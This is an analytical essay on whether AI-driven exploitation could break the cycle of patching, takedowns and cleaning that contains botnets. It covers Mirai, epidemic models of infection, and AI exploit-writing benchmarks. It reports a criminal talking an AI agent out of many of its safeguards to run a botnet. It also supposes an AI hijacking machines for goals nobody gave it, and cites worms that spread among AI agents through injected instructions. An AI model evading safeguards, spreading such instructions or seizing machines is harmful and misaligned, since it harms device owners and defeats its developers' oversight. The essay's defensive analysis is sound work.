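# Would AI-driven exploitation and adaptation break the cycle that contains botnets?

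## Botnets and how they are contained

A botnet is a set of hijacked devices, called bots, that one operator can direct together. A bot may be an office computer, a phone, a home router or a security camera, and its owner usually keeps using it without noticing anything. Criminals have run botnets for more than twenty years. Defenders have never got rid of them, but they have kept cutting them back. The question is whether artificial intelligence would stop defenders from doing so.

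Operators recruit machines by using software flaws and default passwords or by deceiving users. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw, meaning a mistake in a program, to gain access to a machine. With a good exploit, recruitment can run without people. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. WannaCry, a 2017 worm that encrypted files for ransom, reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers through a common file-sharing protocol. That estimate appears in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 essay by the researcher who stopped WannaCry.

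Default passwords are a cruder way in. A manufacturer ships every camera of a model with the same login, and many owners never change it, so the malware only has to try the known logins. Antonakakis, April and colleagues analysed the code of Mirai, a 2016 botnet, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* and found that it began with a list of just 62 logins. An operator who has neither a flaw nor a password to use can trick a person into running the malware. Emotet had infected 1.6 million systems by its takedown in January 2021, according to MalwareTech. It stole each victim's inbox and contact list and sent infected emails in the victim's name. Later versions also replied to messages that the victim had left unanswered.

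A bot usually gets its orders from a control server (often called command and control, or C2), which it contacts repeatedly to check for new ones. In one criminal's botnet, described in TrendAI's 2026 case study *Six Minutes to Compromise*, the bots checked every five seconds. The malware may carry the server's numerical address or a domain name. A domain name lets the operator move to another server and point the name there. Mirai's developers switched from addresses to names after about six weeks. Some botnets are peer-to-peer, with no central server, and their bots pass orders to one another.

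Botnet operators mostly want money. The best-known service they sell is the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which thousands of bots flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that four botnets had hijacked more than three million devices by March 2026, most of them internet-of-things (IoT) devices such as cameras and routers. The operators sold access to other criminals, and some attackers demanded extortion payments. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that the creator of one Mirai variant confessed in court to taking $10,000 from a Liberian internet provider to knock out its competitors. Bots also send spam, steal passwords and relay other criminals' traffic.

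### Patching, takedowns, sinkholes and cleaning

Patching replaces a faulty program with a corrected one, which shrinks the pool of machines an operator can recruit but does not necessarily remove malware already on them. It also depends on someone issuing the patch. According to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, makers of consumer devices ship their software as a single sealed package, so owners cannot replace one faulty component, and discontinued products never get a new package. In July 2026, Censys still found more than 500,000 machines running Boa, a web server discontinued in 2005.

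A takedown is a coordinated seizure or disabling of a botnet's servers, domains or accounts, sometimes with arrests. In the March 2026 operation, American investigators seized domains and virtual servers while Canadian and German authorities targeted the people who ran the botnets. The bots stay infected after a takedown. They keep trying to connect to a server that no longer responds, and anyone who can break into them again can take control of them.

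A sinkhole is a server that defenders run in place of the operator's. If they gain control of the domain name the bots contact, they can point it at their own server, and the bots then report there. This cuts the bots off from their operator and gives the defenders a list of infected addresses. The method does not work on a peer-to-peer botnet, which has no central server to replace. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, describes how defenders instead had to feed false entries into the bots' own contact lists.

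Cleaning removes the malware from the machine. Sometimes this is easy. Mirai did not survive a restart, so unplugging an infected camera was enough to remove it. But a cleaned camera that keeps its old password can be infected again, and somebody has to tell the owner that it needs cleaning. Antonakakis and colleagues pointed out that such devices carry no public sign of who owns them and provide no way to contact the owner. DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems*, a research programme of the American defence department, set out to study whether software agents could neutralise botnet malware even when the owners don't know about it.

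Defenders need all these measures because each leaves problems that another has to fix. A patched machine may still be infected. Taking down the control server leaves machines infected and usually still vulnerable, and restarting them removes the infection but not the vulnerability. In the resulting containment cycle, a botnet grows, somebody discovers it, and patching, takedown and cleaning shrink it, until the next botnet grows from the machines left over.

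### Mirai as an example

Mirai went through most of the cycle in seven months. It started from a single address on August 1, 2016, and infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. Through September it controlled between 200,000 and 300,000 devices, enough to direct 623 gigabits of traffic per second at the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs.

This growth was easy to observe. Antonakakis and colleagues had access to 4.7 million internet addresses used only to record incoming traffic. Because of a shortcut in Mirai's code, a normally random number in each of its probes matched the target's address. The researchers counted 116 billion such probes over the whole study, compared with the roughly 86 that chance would have produced.

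On September 30 Mirai's author published the source code, and copycats set up rival botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues traced 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. In late November one variant added an exploit for home routers, and the number of infected devices jumped to a peak of 600,000. The variant also knocked some 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. The company could update its routers remotely and did so quickly. European networks that had risen sharply in the ranking of infected networks had fallen back by December 10.

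By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 bots remained. The decline was very uneven. Telefónica Colombia's network lost 98.5 percent of its bots, which Antonakakis and colleagues took as a sign that some network operators had intervened. Police arrested the suspected Deutsche Telekom attacker only on February 23, too late to explain much of the decline.

### The argument that AI would break the cycle

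The case for expecting AI to end containment can be set out in six premises.

1. Operators reuse a fixed set of exploits, so patching those flaws stops the spread.
2. Operators rebuild slowly, so a takedown buys time.
3. Their malware contains recognisable code, so a defender who has identified it once can find it elsewhere.
4. Botnets grow fast, and the noise of the growth exposes them.
5. AI would remove each of these four limits.
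6. Defenders' own AI would not make up the difference.

If all six premises hold, the conclusion seems nearly to follow. But premises 1 to 4 must also be the reasons botnets stay limited, because otherwise removing the conditions they describe would change little. The evidence from Mirai is mixed. One group of its operators kept adding new passwords and still ranked only 19th of the 33 groups by traffic to its control servers, while the group that ranked first showed no sign of changing its malware. However, a single new exploit at least doubled the total number of bots. The effect of adaptation therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether it opens up machines that rivals cannot already reach.

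*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, gives the clearest statement of premise 1. They built a laboratory worm that chose its attack for each machine. They write that every earlier worm carried a set of attacks fixed at design time, and that patching against that finite set has so far been enough to interrupt the spread. This is a fair description of one piece of malware, but it fits the people behind the malware less well because they can release a new version, as Mirai's copycats did within two months and without AI.

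TrendAI's case study bears on premise 2. A Russian-speaking criminal told an AI agent to move his control server to a new machine, and the new server was running six minutes later. TrendAI concludes that takedowns lose impact when attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond. The episode tests that claim only under easy conditions, because the botnet consisted of eight computers in a dental clinic, the man chose to move, and his old server was still running. The bots also took longer to move than the server did. According to the log, the move started at 12:42 and all the bots had reconnected by 15:22, though the man was on a break for part of that time.

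The same malware was undisguised, but TrendAI thinks this hardly mattered because the AI could rewrite any part that defenders learned to recognise. Criminals can already buy polymorphic code, which changes its form between copies while doing the same thing, as a service. MalwareTech considers the bought version cheaper and better than anything they could maintain with AI. If such disguise has been on sale for some time and defenders have still cut botnets back, containment may depend less on recognising code than premise 3 implies.

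On premise 4, researchers at the Belfer Center have proposed collecting enough network traffic data to spot botnets while they are still forming, when they could be easier to disrupt. An operator who recruits slowly would be harder to detect this way. But operators can recruit slowly without AI, and a botnet that stays small to avoid detection is still limited in size, which is one of the things containment is supposed to achieve.

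The sharpest disagreement is over premises 5 and 6. MalwareTech holds that fast automated attacks are decades old and that most criminals have not taken up generative AI. Its essay still partly supports premise 6. An attacking AI needs one route in and can tell at each step whether it has succeeded, whereas a defending AI must locate the intruder, avoid false alarms and keep the service running. MalwareTech recommends hardening networks in advance, which requires no AI, instead of relying on reaction. That is good advice for a company with an IT department, but it helps much less with a discontinued camera whose owner does not know that it has a password. Just Security has published a more cautious view, that nobody yet knows how autonomous hacking agents will shift the balance between attackers and defenders, but defenders cannot assume that the balance will recover on its own, since utilities,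 hospitals and the volunteers behind open-source software already struggle to keep up.

### What "contained" means

A contained botnet is limited in size, lifetime and usefulness to its operator, but it may still exist. Defenders rarely eradicate botnets, so if containment meant eradication, there would be almost no containment for AI to break.

These measures can give different results for the same botnet. Sality survived for 23 years, which is a poor result on lifetime, but it had little more than 15,000 bots when defenders cut it off. The March 2026 takedown is harder to judge. Only 9 percent of the reported control servers of Aisuru, one of the four botnets, stayed active afterwards, yet within four months the number of reported servers had more than doubled from its level before the takedown. Censys took these figures from a public database that volunteers fill, and advises reading them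 as a trend rather than a count. Kimwolf, another of the four, broke up into more than 20 competing botnets. Its record-breaking attacks slowed, so the operation reduced what any one operator could do. Over the same period, the number of devices taking part in DDoS attacks each day rose from roughly 1 million to 8 or 9 million.

Containment was already imperfect, so a large or persistent botnet is not in itself evidence that AI has changed anything. The evidence would have to be that AI-driven botnets grow larger, last longer or earn more than botnets like Kimwolf do without AI.

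### Three kinds of operator

Reports of "AI-powered" botnets tend to group together situations that call for different responses. In the simplest, a person does the hacking and uses AI for parts of it. For example, the man in TrendAI's logs had a model guess variants of stolen passwords, then fed the guesses into a password-guessing tool.

He ran his botnet through an AI agent, Google's Gemini. He typed requests in Russian, such as asking which machines were online, and the agent wrote the code, configured the servers and tracked down faults. He wrote 11 percent of the text in the logs. He still chose the victims and the aims, so his arrest would have left no one to choose them.

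The last possibility is that an AI acts against its developers' wishes and hijacks machines for goals nobody gave it. None of the botnets described so far is an example of this. The term "AI operator" covers both this case and an agent run by a person, because an AI system runs the botnet in both, but the obstacles differ. The man in the logs depended on a company's model, and although he had talked it out of many of its safeguards, it refused when he asked for a self-spreading "agent-bomb" to infect as many machines as possible. An AI running on stolen hardware would not depend on a company that could refuse it, and it would have no human accomplice for the police to arrest. But it would need machines powerful enough to run the model, which a botnet of cameras and home routers does not provide.

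## A simple model of infection, patching and cleaning

Whether a botnet grows or shrinks depends on how fast it infects machines and how fast people patch and clean them. Epidemiologists have had equations for this kind of process for about a century, and computer scientists have applied them to malware since the early 1990s. We can use them to estimate how much a given speed-up would matter, and on which devices, but not to predict how good AI will become at finding flaws.

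### Epidemic models of malware

In *Computer Viruses*, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) reviewed the models they had built at IBM. Each machine in these models is either infected or not. Each day, an infected machine has some probability of passing the virus on (the birth rate) and some probability of being found and cleaned (the death rate). If the birth rate is lower than the death rate, the virus dies out. If it is higher, the virus may take hold, and the number of infected machines then rises to a plateau. In a simulation of 100 machines with a birth rate five times the death rate, the infection reached a plateau. With a birth rate 10 percent below the death rate, it spread to a few machines and disappeared.

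Thousands of viruses existed, but fewer than 10 percent of them had ever turned up in the several hundred thousand PCs that IBM's group monitored. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the threshold.

The viruses of that time travelled mostly on floppy disks. Code Red, a worm that spread in July 2001, attacked web servers directly over the internet. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its growth with a single equation:

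da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable servers already infected, and K is the number of servers that each infected server compromises per hour at the start. Growth is exponential at first and slows as more of the servers the worm reaches are already infected. A K of 1.8 fitted the data for July 19. When the worm became active again on August 1, K was about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred from this that slightly more than half of the systems had been fixed in the 11 days between.

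That equation leaves out patching and cleaning during the outbreak. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, thought this a serious omission, since more than 150,000 of some 350,000 infected computers were no longer active before the worm stopped itself at midnight. Their "two-factor" model removes both infected and vulnerable machines over time, and lets the infection rate fall because the worm's own traffic was congesting routers. They estimated that Code Red had infected about 60 percent of the vulnerable servers online by 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and colleagues had concluded that it had reached almost all of them. Zou and colleagues chose their parameters to match the data, so the model's good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, but it is plausible that the earlier estimate was too high.

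They also rejected the IBM group's assumption that a cleaned machine can be infected again immediately, arguing that a patched machine is probably immune to the same worm. This is reasonable for one worm with one exploit, but if an operator has a steady supply of new exploits, a patch protects a machine only until the next one arrives. A model of adaptation therefore needs a way for protected machines to become vulnerable again.

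### A model with a supply of new exploits

Let s be the share of machines that are vulnerable, x the share that are infected and p the share that are protected, so that s + x + p = 1. Four daily rates move machines between these groups:

- b is the number of machines one bot would infect per day if every machine it reached were vulnerable.
- g is the rate at which people clean and patch infected machines.
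- m is the rate at which people patch vulnerable machines.
- v is the rate at which new exploits make protected machines vulnerable.

A rate of 1/30 means that the event takes 30 days on average. The shares then change as follows:

ds/dt = vp − bsx − ms

dx/dt = bsx − gx

dp/dt = gx + ms − vp

To find the threshold, start with no bots at all. Patching and new exploits then balance when ms = vp, and since s + p = 1, the vulnerable share is v/(m + v). Now add one bot. It infects b × v/(m + v) machines a day and lasts 1/g days, so over its lifetime it infects

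R = (b/g) × v/(m + v)

others. If R is below 1, each bot fails to replace itself and the botnet dies out. If R is above 1, the botnet grows until it has used up enough vulnerable machines to stop growing. That happens when bs = g, so s = g/b, and the other equations then give the infected share:

x = [v(1 − s) − ms]/(g + v)

This equals v/(g + v) × (1 − 1/R). The first factor depends on the speed of new exploits relative to cleaning, and the second depends on how far R is above the threshold.

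New exploits are the main source of v, but newly connected machines can also add to it. Code Red came back every month through the end of 2001, and Staniford and colleagues suspected that this was because people were connecting new servers with the vulnerable software installed by default. The equations are the same whether the operator is a criminal using AI or an AI acting for itself, and only the rates they can reach differ.

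### Three illustrative cases

The rates below are invented to show how the formula behaves. In all three cases b is 0.5, so a bot surrounded by vulnerable machines would infect one every two days.

| Case | Average time to clean (1/g) | Average time to patch (1/m) | Average time until a new exploit opens a protected machine (1/v) | R | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow exploits | 30 days | 30 days | 730 days | 0.59 | none |
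| Fast exploits | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 5 | 27% |
| Fast exploits and fast defence | 3 days | 2 days | 60 days | 0.05 | none |

With slow exploits, only about 4 percent of machines are vulnerable at any time. A bot infects about 0.02 machines a day for 30 days, or 0.59 machines in total, so the botnet slowly dies out. It halves about every 51 days, and a botnet of 100,000 bots would still have about 700 a year later.

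With fast exploits, the exploit supply is twelve times larger, a third of all machines are vulnerable before the botnet arrives, and R rises to 5. Doubling the original supply would be enough to let the botnet persist, because R passes 1 once a new exploit makes each protected machine vulnerable about every 420 days.

Fast defence brings R down to 0.05, which is lower than defenders need. Patching in two days while cleaning still takes 30 gives an R of 0.48, and cleaning in three days while patching still takes 30 gives 0.5. Either improvement alone would keep R below 1, which is encouraging because different people often do the patching and the cleaning. Patching in two days is demanding, however. If slightly more than half of the Code Red servers were fixed in 11 days, the average wait was roughly two weeks.

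The results also depend heavily on b, and 0.5 is low. Code Red's rate was 1.8 infections per hour, or 43 per day, which gives an R of about 51 in the slow-exploit case and about 4 even with fast defence. Mirai's growth during its first day corresponds to a rate of about 2 per day. Against a very fast worm, defenders would have to reduce b itself, for example by filtering the worm's traffic, as some network operators did with Code Red.

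### Whether faster patching cancels faster exploits

When v is much smaller than m, R is approximately bv/(gm). Ten times as many exploits then multiply R by about ten, and patching ten times faster cancels the increase. The cancellation is exact for any v, because R depends on m and v only through their ratio. So if AI sped up attackers and defenders equally, it would not by itself push a botnet over the threshold. This counts against the premise that defenders' AI could not make up the difference, provided the speed-ups are equal.

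If new exploits and patching both became ten times faster than in the fast-exploit case, R would stay at 5, but the infected share would rise from 27 to 67 percent, because cleaned machines would become vulnerable again much sooner. To bring the share back down, cleaning would have to speed up too. If all four rates rose tenfold, the share would return to 27 percent, though ten times as many machines would be infected per day as in the fast-exploit case.

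Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, found the same pattern in a model of open software flaws. They treated the flaws as a queue that grows as new ones appear and shrinks as defenders patch them or attackers exploit them. When new flaws, attacks and patches all came four times faster, the number of open flaws did not change, but exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When they sped up everything except patching, the number of open flaws rose from 42 to 81 percent of their reference level, and exploits rose to 13.23 per unit of time. A defender who sped up patching to match the attackers would therefore still see more exploits than before, but fewer than if patching had stayed at its old speed.

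Speeding up attackers and defenders by the same factor can still cross a threshold if some of the relevant rates stay unchanged. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, modelled attackers who gather around a flaw and draw in others. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate (the rate at which they arrive minus the rate at which they leave) is below both the rate at which defenders discover the flaw and their spare patching capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attacker draws in 1.2 others a day, attackers leave at a rate of 0.5, and defenders discover flaws at a rate of 1. Growth is then 0.7, which is below the discovery rate. If AI triples recruitment and discovery but attackers leave no faster, growth rises to 3.1 while the discovery rate rises only to 3, so the expected number of exploits is no longer finite.

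Patching capacity is the factor most likely to stay unchanged. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, points out that people have to check, test and install each fix, and can handle only a limited number. When AI finds flaws faster than people can process the fixes, a backlog builds up, and urgent flaws wait behind minor ones. In the simple model, a rise in v can then lower m. The cancellation therefore fails when defenders need it, unless they automate the installation of patches as well as the search for flaws.

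### Devices that never receive patches

For a discontinued camera or router, m is zero. The fraction v/(m + v) then equals 1 whatever v is, so the exploit supply drops out of the calculation and R is b/g, or 15 with the illustrative rates. If cleaning only removes the malware, as restarting a Mirai-infected camera did, the device is immediately vulnerable again, and the infected share settles at 1 − g/b, or 93 percent.

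The IBM group used this model for floppy-disk viruses, and researchers still use it. *AgentWorm* (2026) applies it to a worm that spreads among AI agents by feeding them malicious instructions. Even among agents running the most resistant AI model in the study, about 95 percent ended up infected when 5 percent of infected agents recovered in each cycle.

New exploits therefore matter most on machines whose owners patch promptly, because devices that are never patched are already vulnerable. Going from slow to fast exploits raises the vulnerable share of regularly patched machines from 4 to 33 percent, while the share for never-patched devices stays at 100 percent. An AI that is good at finding flaws would mostly extend botnets from neglected cameras to well-maintained computers, which are also more useful to an operator who needs computing power.

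A discontinued device with no known flaw and no default password is an exception, because it is protected for now. A single exploit would make every device of that model permanently vulnerable. Mirai's router exploit shows how many devices such a discovery can add to a botnet, although some of those routers could still receive updates.

Neglected devices can also endanger well-kept ones. Suppose one botnet can infect both kinds, and each bot is equally likely to reach either. In the slow-exploit case, R exceeds 1 once about 3 percent of all machines are never patched. Botnets would then persist without AI, which is closer to their actual history than the extinction shown in the table.

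### Testing the assumptions

In the model, every bot is equally likely to reach every machine. Zou and colleagues defended this assumption for worms like Code Red, which tried random addresses and could reach any server directly. The assumption fits email malware poorly, because email malware spreads through people's address books. White and colleagues found that when people exchange software only locally, infections can grow roughly linearly, so the model can overstate the speed of an outbreak. Local spread also lets defenders search for more infections near a known one. The 1993 IBM study suggested that well-protected businesses had so few infections because staff who found one infected machine then checked its neighbours.

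Uneven contact can also make malware harder to eliminate. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes, in a passage on worms, that the epidemic threshold falls toward zero in a scale-free network, where a few hubs have very many connections. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports experiments in which a few AI agents did most of the spreading. An average R can hide such differences, and defenders who find the main spreaders could achieve more than the average suggests.

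It is less clear whether to protect the hubs or patch faster. Faghani writes that in networks with hubs, segmentation (restricting which systems can reach each other) can reduce the spread more than faster patching does. But in the paper's own simulation of such a network, doubling patching capacity left a lower risk score (0.657) than weakening the links by 60 percent (0.828). Doing both left a score of 0.623. The simulation modeled a company with 260 systems, so its results may not apply to home devices.

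A more basic assumption is that existing bots recruit the new ones. Levy, Rubin and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations*, tested this assumption on a year of reports from Microsoft's antivirus software. They fitted two models to data on 130 malware files of all kinds, one in which machines infect each other and one in which a central source, such as a malicious website, infects them all. The central-source model fitted better for 99 of the 130 files. The fits were poor, with an average correlation of 0.30. But when they compared the method's classifications with an expert's, its only errors were classifying central-source malware as machine-to-machine, so 99 may be too low.

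With a central source, there is no threshold below which the botnet dies out. It persists as long as the operator's server keeps infecting some vulnerable machines. More exploits still mean a larger botnet. If the server infects 1 percent of vulnerable machines each day and the bots infect none, the slow-exploit case ends with 0.9 percent of all machines infected and the fast-exploit case with 7.7 percent. Shutting down the server would stop recruitment completely, whereas a worm can keep spreading without one.

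Constant rates are wrong in at least two ways. One is that there may be no patch when a new exploit appears. *Effective Delayed Patching for Transient Malware Control on Networks* (2025) criticises threshold models for assuming a cure is ready, when identifying the exploit alone can take days or weeks. With a b of 0.5, every machine vulnerable and nobody able to clean any, a botnet would grow about 1,100-fold in two weeks if it did not run short of targets. The threshold leaves out exploit speed, which has to be measured to find out how often attackers get such a head start.

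At a constant rate of 1/30, only about five machines in a million would remain unpatched after a year. Yun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 flaws in open-source projects and found that very long delays were much more common than a constant rate would produce. Those delays cover only the time developers took to fix the flaws. Owners then have to install the fix, which adds to the delay. A population with a few very slow patchers behaves like the mixture of patched and never-patched machines above, so the simple formula probably overstates how well defenders do.

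Cleaning seems to fit the assumption better, up to a point. Levy and colleagues studied 188 pieces of malware that the antivirus software had been updated to detect. If fewer than about 60 percent of the susceptible machines were already infected by then, the spread ended after 51 days on average, regardless of how many were infected. Above 60 percent, it took 164 days.

The model leaves out takedowns. A takedown changes neither the supply of exploits nor the speed of patching, so if R was 5 beforehand, the conditions for regrowth remain. How soon the botnet regrows depends on whether anyone is left to rebuild it.

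Finally, the model's four rates don't reflect how an operator might react to defenders. Staniford and colleagues were already worried about "updatable" worms, to which an attacker could send new code after release. Guan and colleagues built an adaptive laboratory worm that needed no such updates. An operator with either kind of worm may respond to faster patching by searching faster for new exploits, in which case v would rise along with m.

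Attackers might also react by giving up. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses a game in which a defender first decides how much to spend on finding and repairing weaknesses, and an attacker then decides how hard to search for them. If the defender spends enough, searching is no longer worthwhile and the attacker stops. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, so it offers only an analogy for botnets, and the analogy depends on the attacker having costs to weigh. But the laboratory worm ran its AI model on the machines it had hijacked, so a further infection cost its operator nothing.

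## Finding and exploiting flaws before they are patched

In the simple model, v is how often a new exploit opens up machines that were protected. To produce one, someone has to find a flaw, write code that gains access through it, and get that code to work unattended on thousands of machines with different versions and settings. AI has clearly changed the first two steps, but there is much less evidence on whether it has changed the third.

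An operator can also exploit flaws that someone else has found. When a vendor releases a patch, anyone can compare the old program with the new one to see what changed, and many owners take weeks to install the patch. Researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploit it before a patch exists, and an n-day if they first exploit it afterwards.

### Finding flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover flaws. The number of flaws disclosed per month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's (2026) article about the study in The Record.

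Much of this growth seems to come from ordinary researchers with AI tools. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, says AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing" (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Yet VulnCheck credits only 442 of the year's records, about 0.5 percent, to the AI developer Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic had given selected organisations access to a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software. If so few of the new records come from Anthropic, keeping one strong model from criminals would not stop them from using AI to search for flaws.

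It is also unclear how much better that model is at searching. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched more. AISLE, a startup, says even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

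The AI model Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked code library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it found more than earlier AI tools had. Those tools had already searched the same code, so the result is at least as much evidence of their quality as of Mythos's limits. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That would help both attackers and defenders, who have to spend time checking what the AI reports.

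### Writing exploits

The improvement in writing exploits is much clearer. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was modestly better than Mythos Preview. It completed 36.7 percent of runs in a test of multi-step attacks, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. These results are from June, so they are best read as a minimum for what models can do now.

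ExploitGym tests models on 898 real flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel and other programs. The model receives a description of a flaw and must use that flaw to run its own code on the target, with the standard protections switched off. ExploitBench leaves the protections on, but it covers only 41 flaws, all in the JavaScript engine.

In both tests the model starts from a known flaw, much like a botnet operator who has just read about a new patch. Neither test includes the cameras and home routers that make up many botnets. These devices often have weaker protections than a browser, so the scores may understate how well the models would do against them.

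The tests measure what a model can do when somebody asks it to. A criminal using the model and an AI acting for itself could both use this ability, but the criminal may have to get past the developer's safeguards first.

All the evidence from outside the laboratory concerns people using AI. Google has reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it on a wide scale, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit. One exploit is not enough to show a trend, but a botnet operator would also want to use an exploit on a wide scale.

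According to Greig, Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation in 2026 to the fast use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". One of their analysts, Kelli Vanderlee, suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare patches, advisories and sample code than to search for unknown flaws. If so, each patch a vendor publishes also helps attackers, and helps them more as AI gets better at reading patches.

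The growing volume of public exploit code is a less reliable sign. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, a monthly rate about 40 percent higher than in 2025. But fake AI-written exploits had become common, and the reviewers' usual reason for rejecting an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no exploit.

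### From a working exploit to mass infection

Two flaws from 2023 show why a working exploit does not automatically lead to mass infection. Both scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and had public exploit code. One, in a payment plug-in for online shops, was simple to exploit, and attackers soon automated it. The other was in Fortinet's software for remote access to company networks. Exploiting it was slow and unreliable because an attacker had to corrupt the device's memory in a precise way despite several protections. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* attributes this explanation to Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* adds that almost three months passed between the release of the public exploit for the Fortinet flaw and its first known use.

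AI would make the most difference to flaws like Fortinet's, because attackers already exploited simple ones quickly. In 2024 the internet company Akamai found RedTail, malware that mines cryptocurrency on hijacked servers, exploiting a flaw in the web language PHP within days of its disclosure. RondoDox, a botnet that appeared in 2025, exploited both new and old flaws. The security company Trend Micro counted more than 50, in products from more than 30 manufacturers. In December 2025 another company, CloudSEK, saw RondoDox scanning for React2Shell, a flaw in software used by many websites, five days after the flaw was disclosed. When an exploit is simple and public, an operator can add it to an existing scanning program without AI.

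Attackers can be even faster. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck set up decoy servers in seven countries running OpenEMR, a free program for managing patient records. Attackers began exploiting five new flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers on November 8, 2026, so better tools than the ones they used could have saved them at most a day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses.

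Most exploits also reach few organisations, and speed is not what limits them. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* found evidence that attackers had exploited 473 of the more than 18,000 flaws published in 2019. Only 6 percent of those, or about 28 flaws, were exploited at more than one in 100 organisations. To build a large botnet, an operator needs one of these rare flaws or a combination of many lesser ones, such as RondoDox used. AI could help with either, but nobody has yet measured whether AI-written exploits spread more widely than human-written ones.

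### Measured time to exploit

Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. Mandiant's average time to exploit has fallen for years. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the figures for 2018, 2024 and 2025, and the two articles on Mandiant's 2023 study cover the years in between.

| Period | Average time to exploit |
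|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 days |
| Early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

Kutscher (2026) confirms the last figure on Mandiant's own page, writing in *M-Trends 2026* that the mean time to exploit had dropped to an estimated −7 days and that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch is out. He gives no method for the estimate, but accounts of the 2023 study describe how Mandiant has calculated such averages. For 138 flaws from that year that attackers were known to have exploited, Mandiant averaged the time from patch to first exploitation, counting it as negative when exploitation came first. Of these flaws, 97 (70 percent) were zero-days and 41 were n-days.

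The average can therefore be negative even if attackers exploit some flaws only after the patch. If they exploited half the flaws 24 days before the patch and half 10 days after it, the average would be −7, and prompt patching would still stop the second half. Lammerts (2025), in *Understanding the new negative time-to-exploit*, concludes from the 2024 average, which rests on 112 flaws, that defenders have lost the race to patch. The average cannot show this, because it leaves out every flaw that nobody exploited, and it counts every n-day at its full interval even if owners patched in time.

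The averages also depend heavily on a few unusual cases. According to prog.world, Mandiant left 15 flaws with very long intervals out of its 2023 figure. Including them would have raised the average from 5 days to 47. The intervals have probably shortened since 2018, but the averages don't reliably show by how much.

For a botnet, the n-days matter more than the average. CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 12 percent of the 2023 n-days within a day, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. If owners patch at a constant rate, an attacker who needs a week after the patch's release to exploit a flaw can still reach 79 percent of machines when patching takes 30 days on average, but only 3 percent when it takes two days. Patching speed makes no difference against a zero-day until a patch is released.

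Mandiant's sample is also a poor match for botnets. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (Mandiant, 2026) bases its metrics on investigations of targeted attacks, and the three most exploited flaws in those cases were all in business server software. The 2023 study's definition of a zero-day leaves out discontinued products (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*). A discontinued camera gets no patches, so it has no time between patch and exploit to measure.

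There is also little reason to credit the fall to AI. Most of it happened before 2024, when models were still weak at writing exploits, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Zero-day exploitation did not become much more common either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

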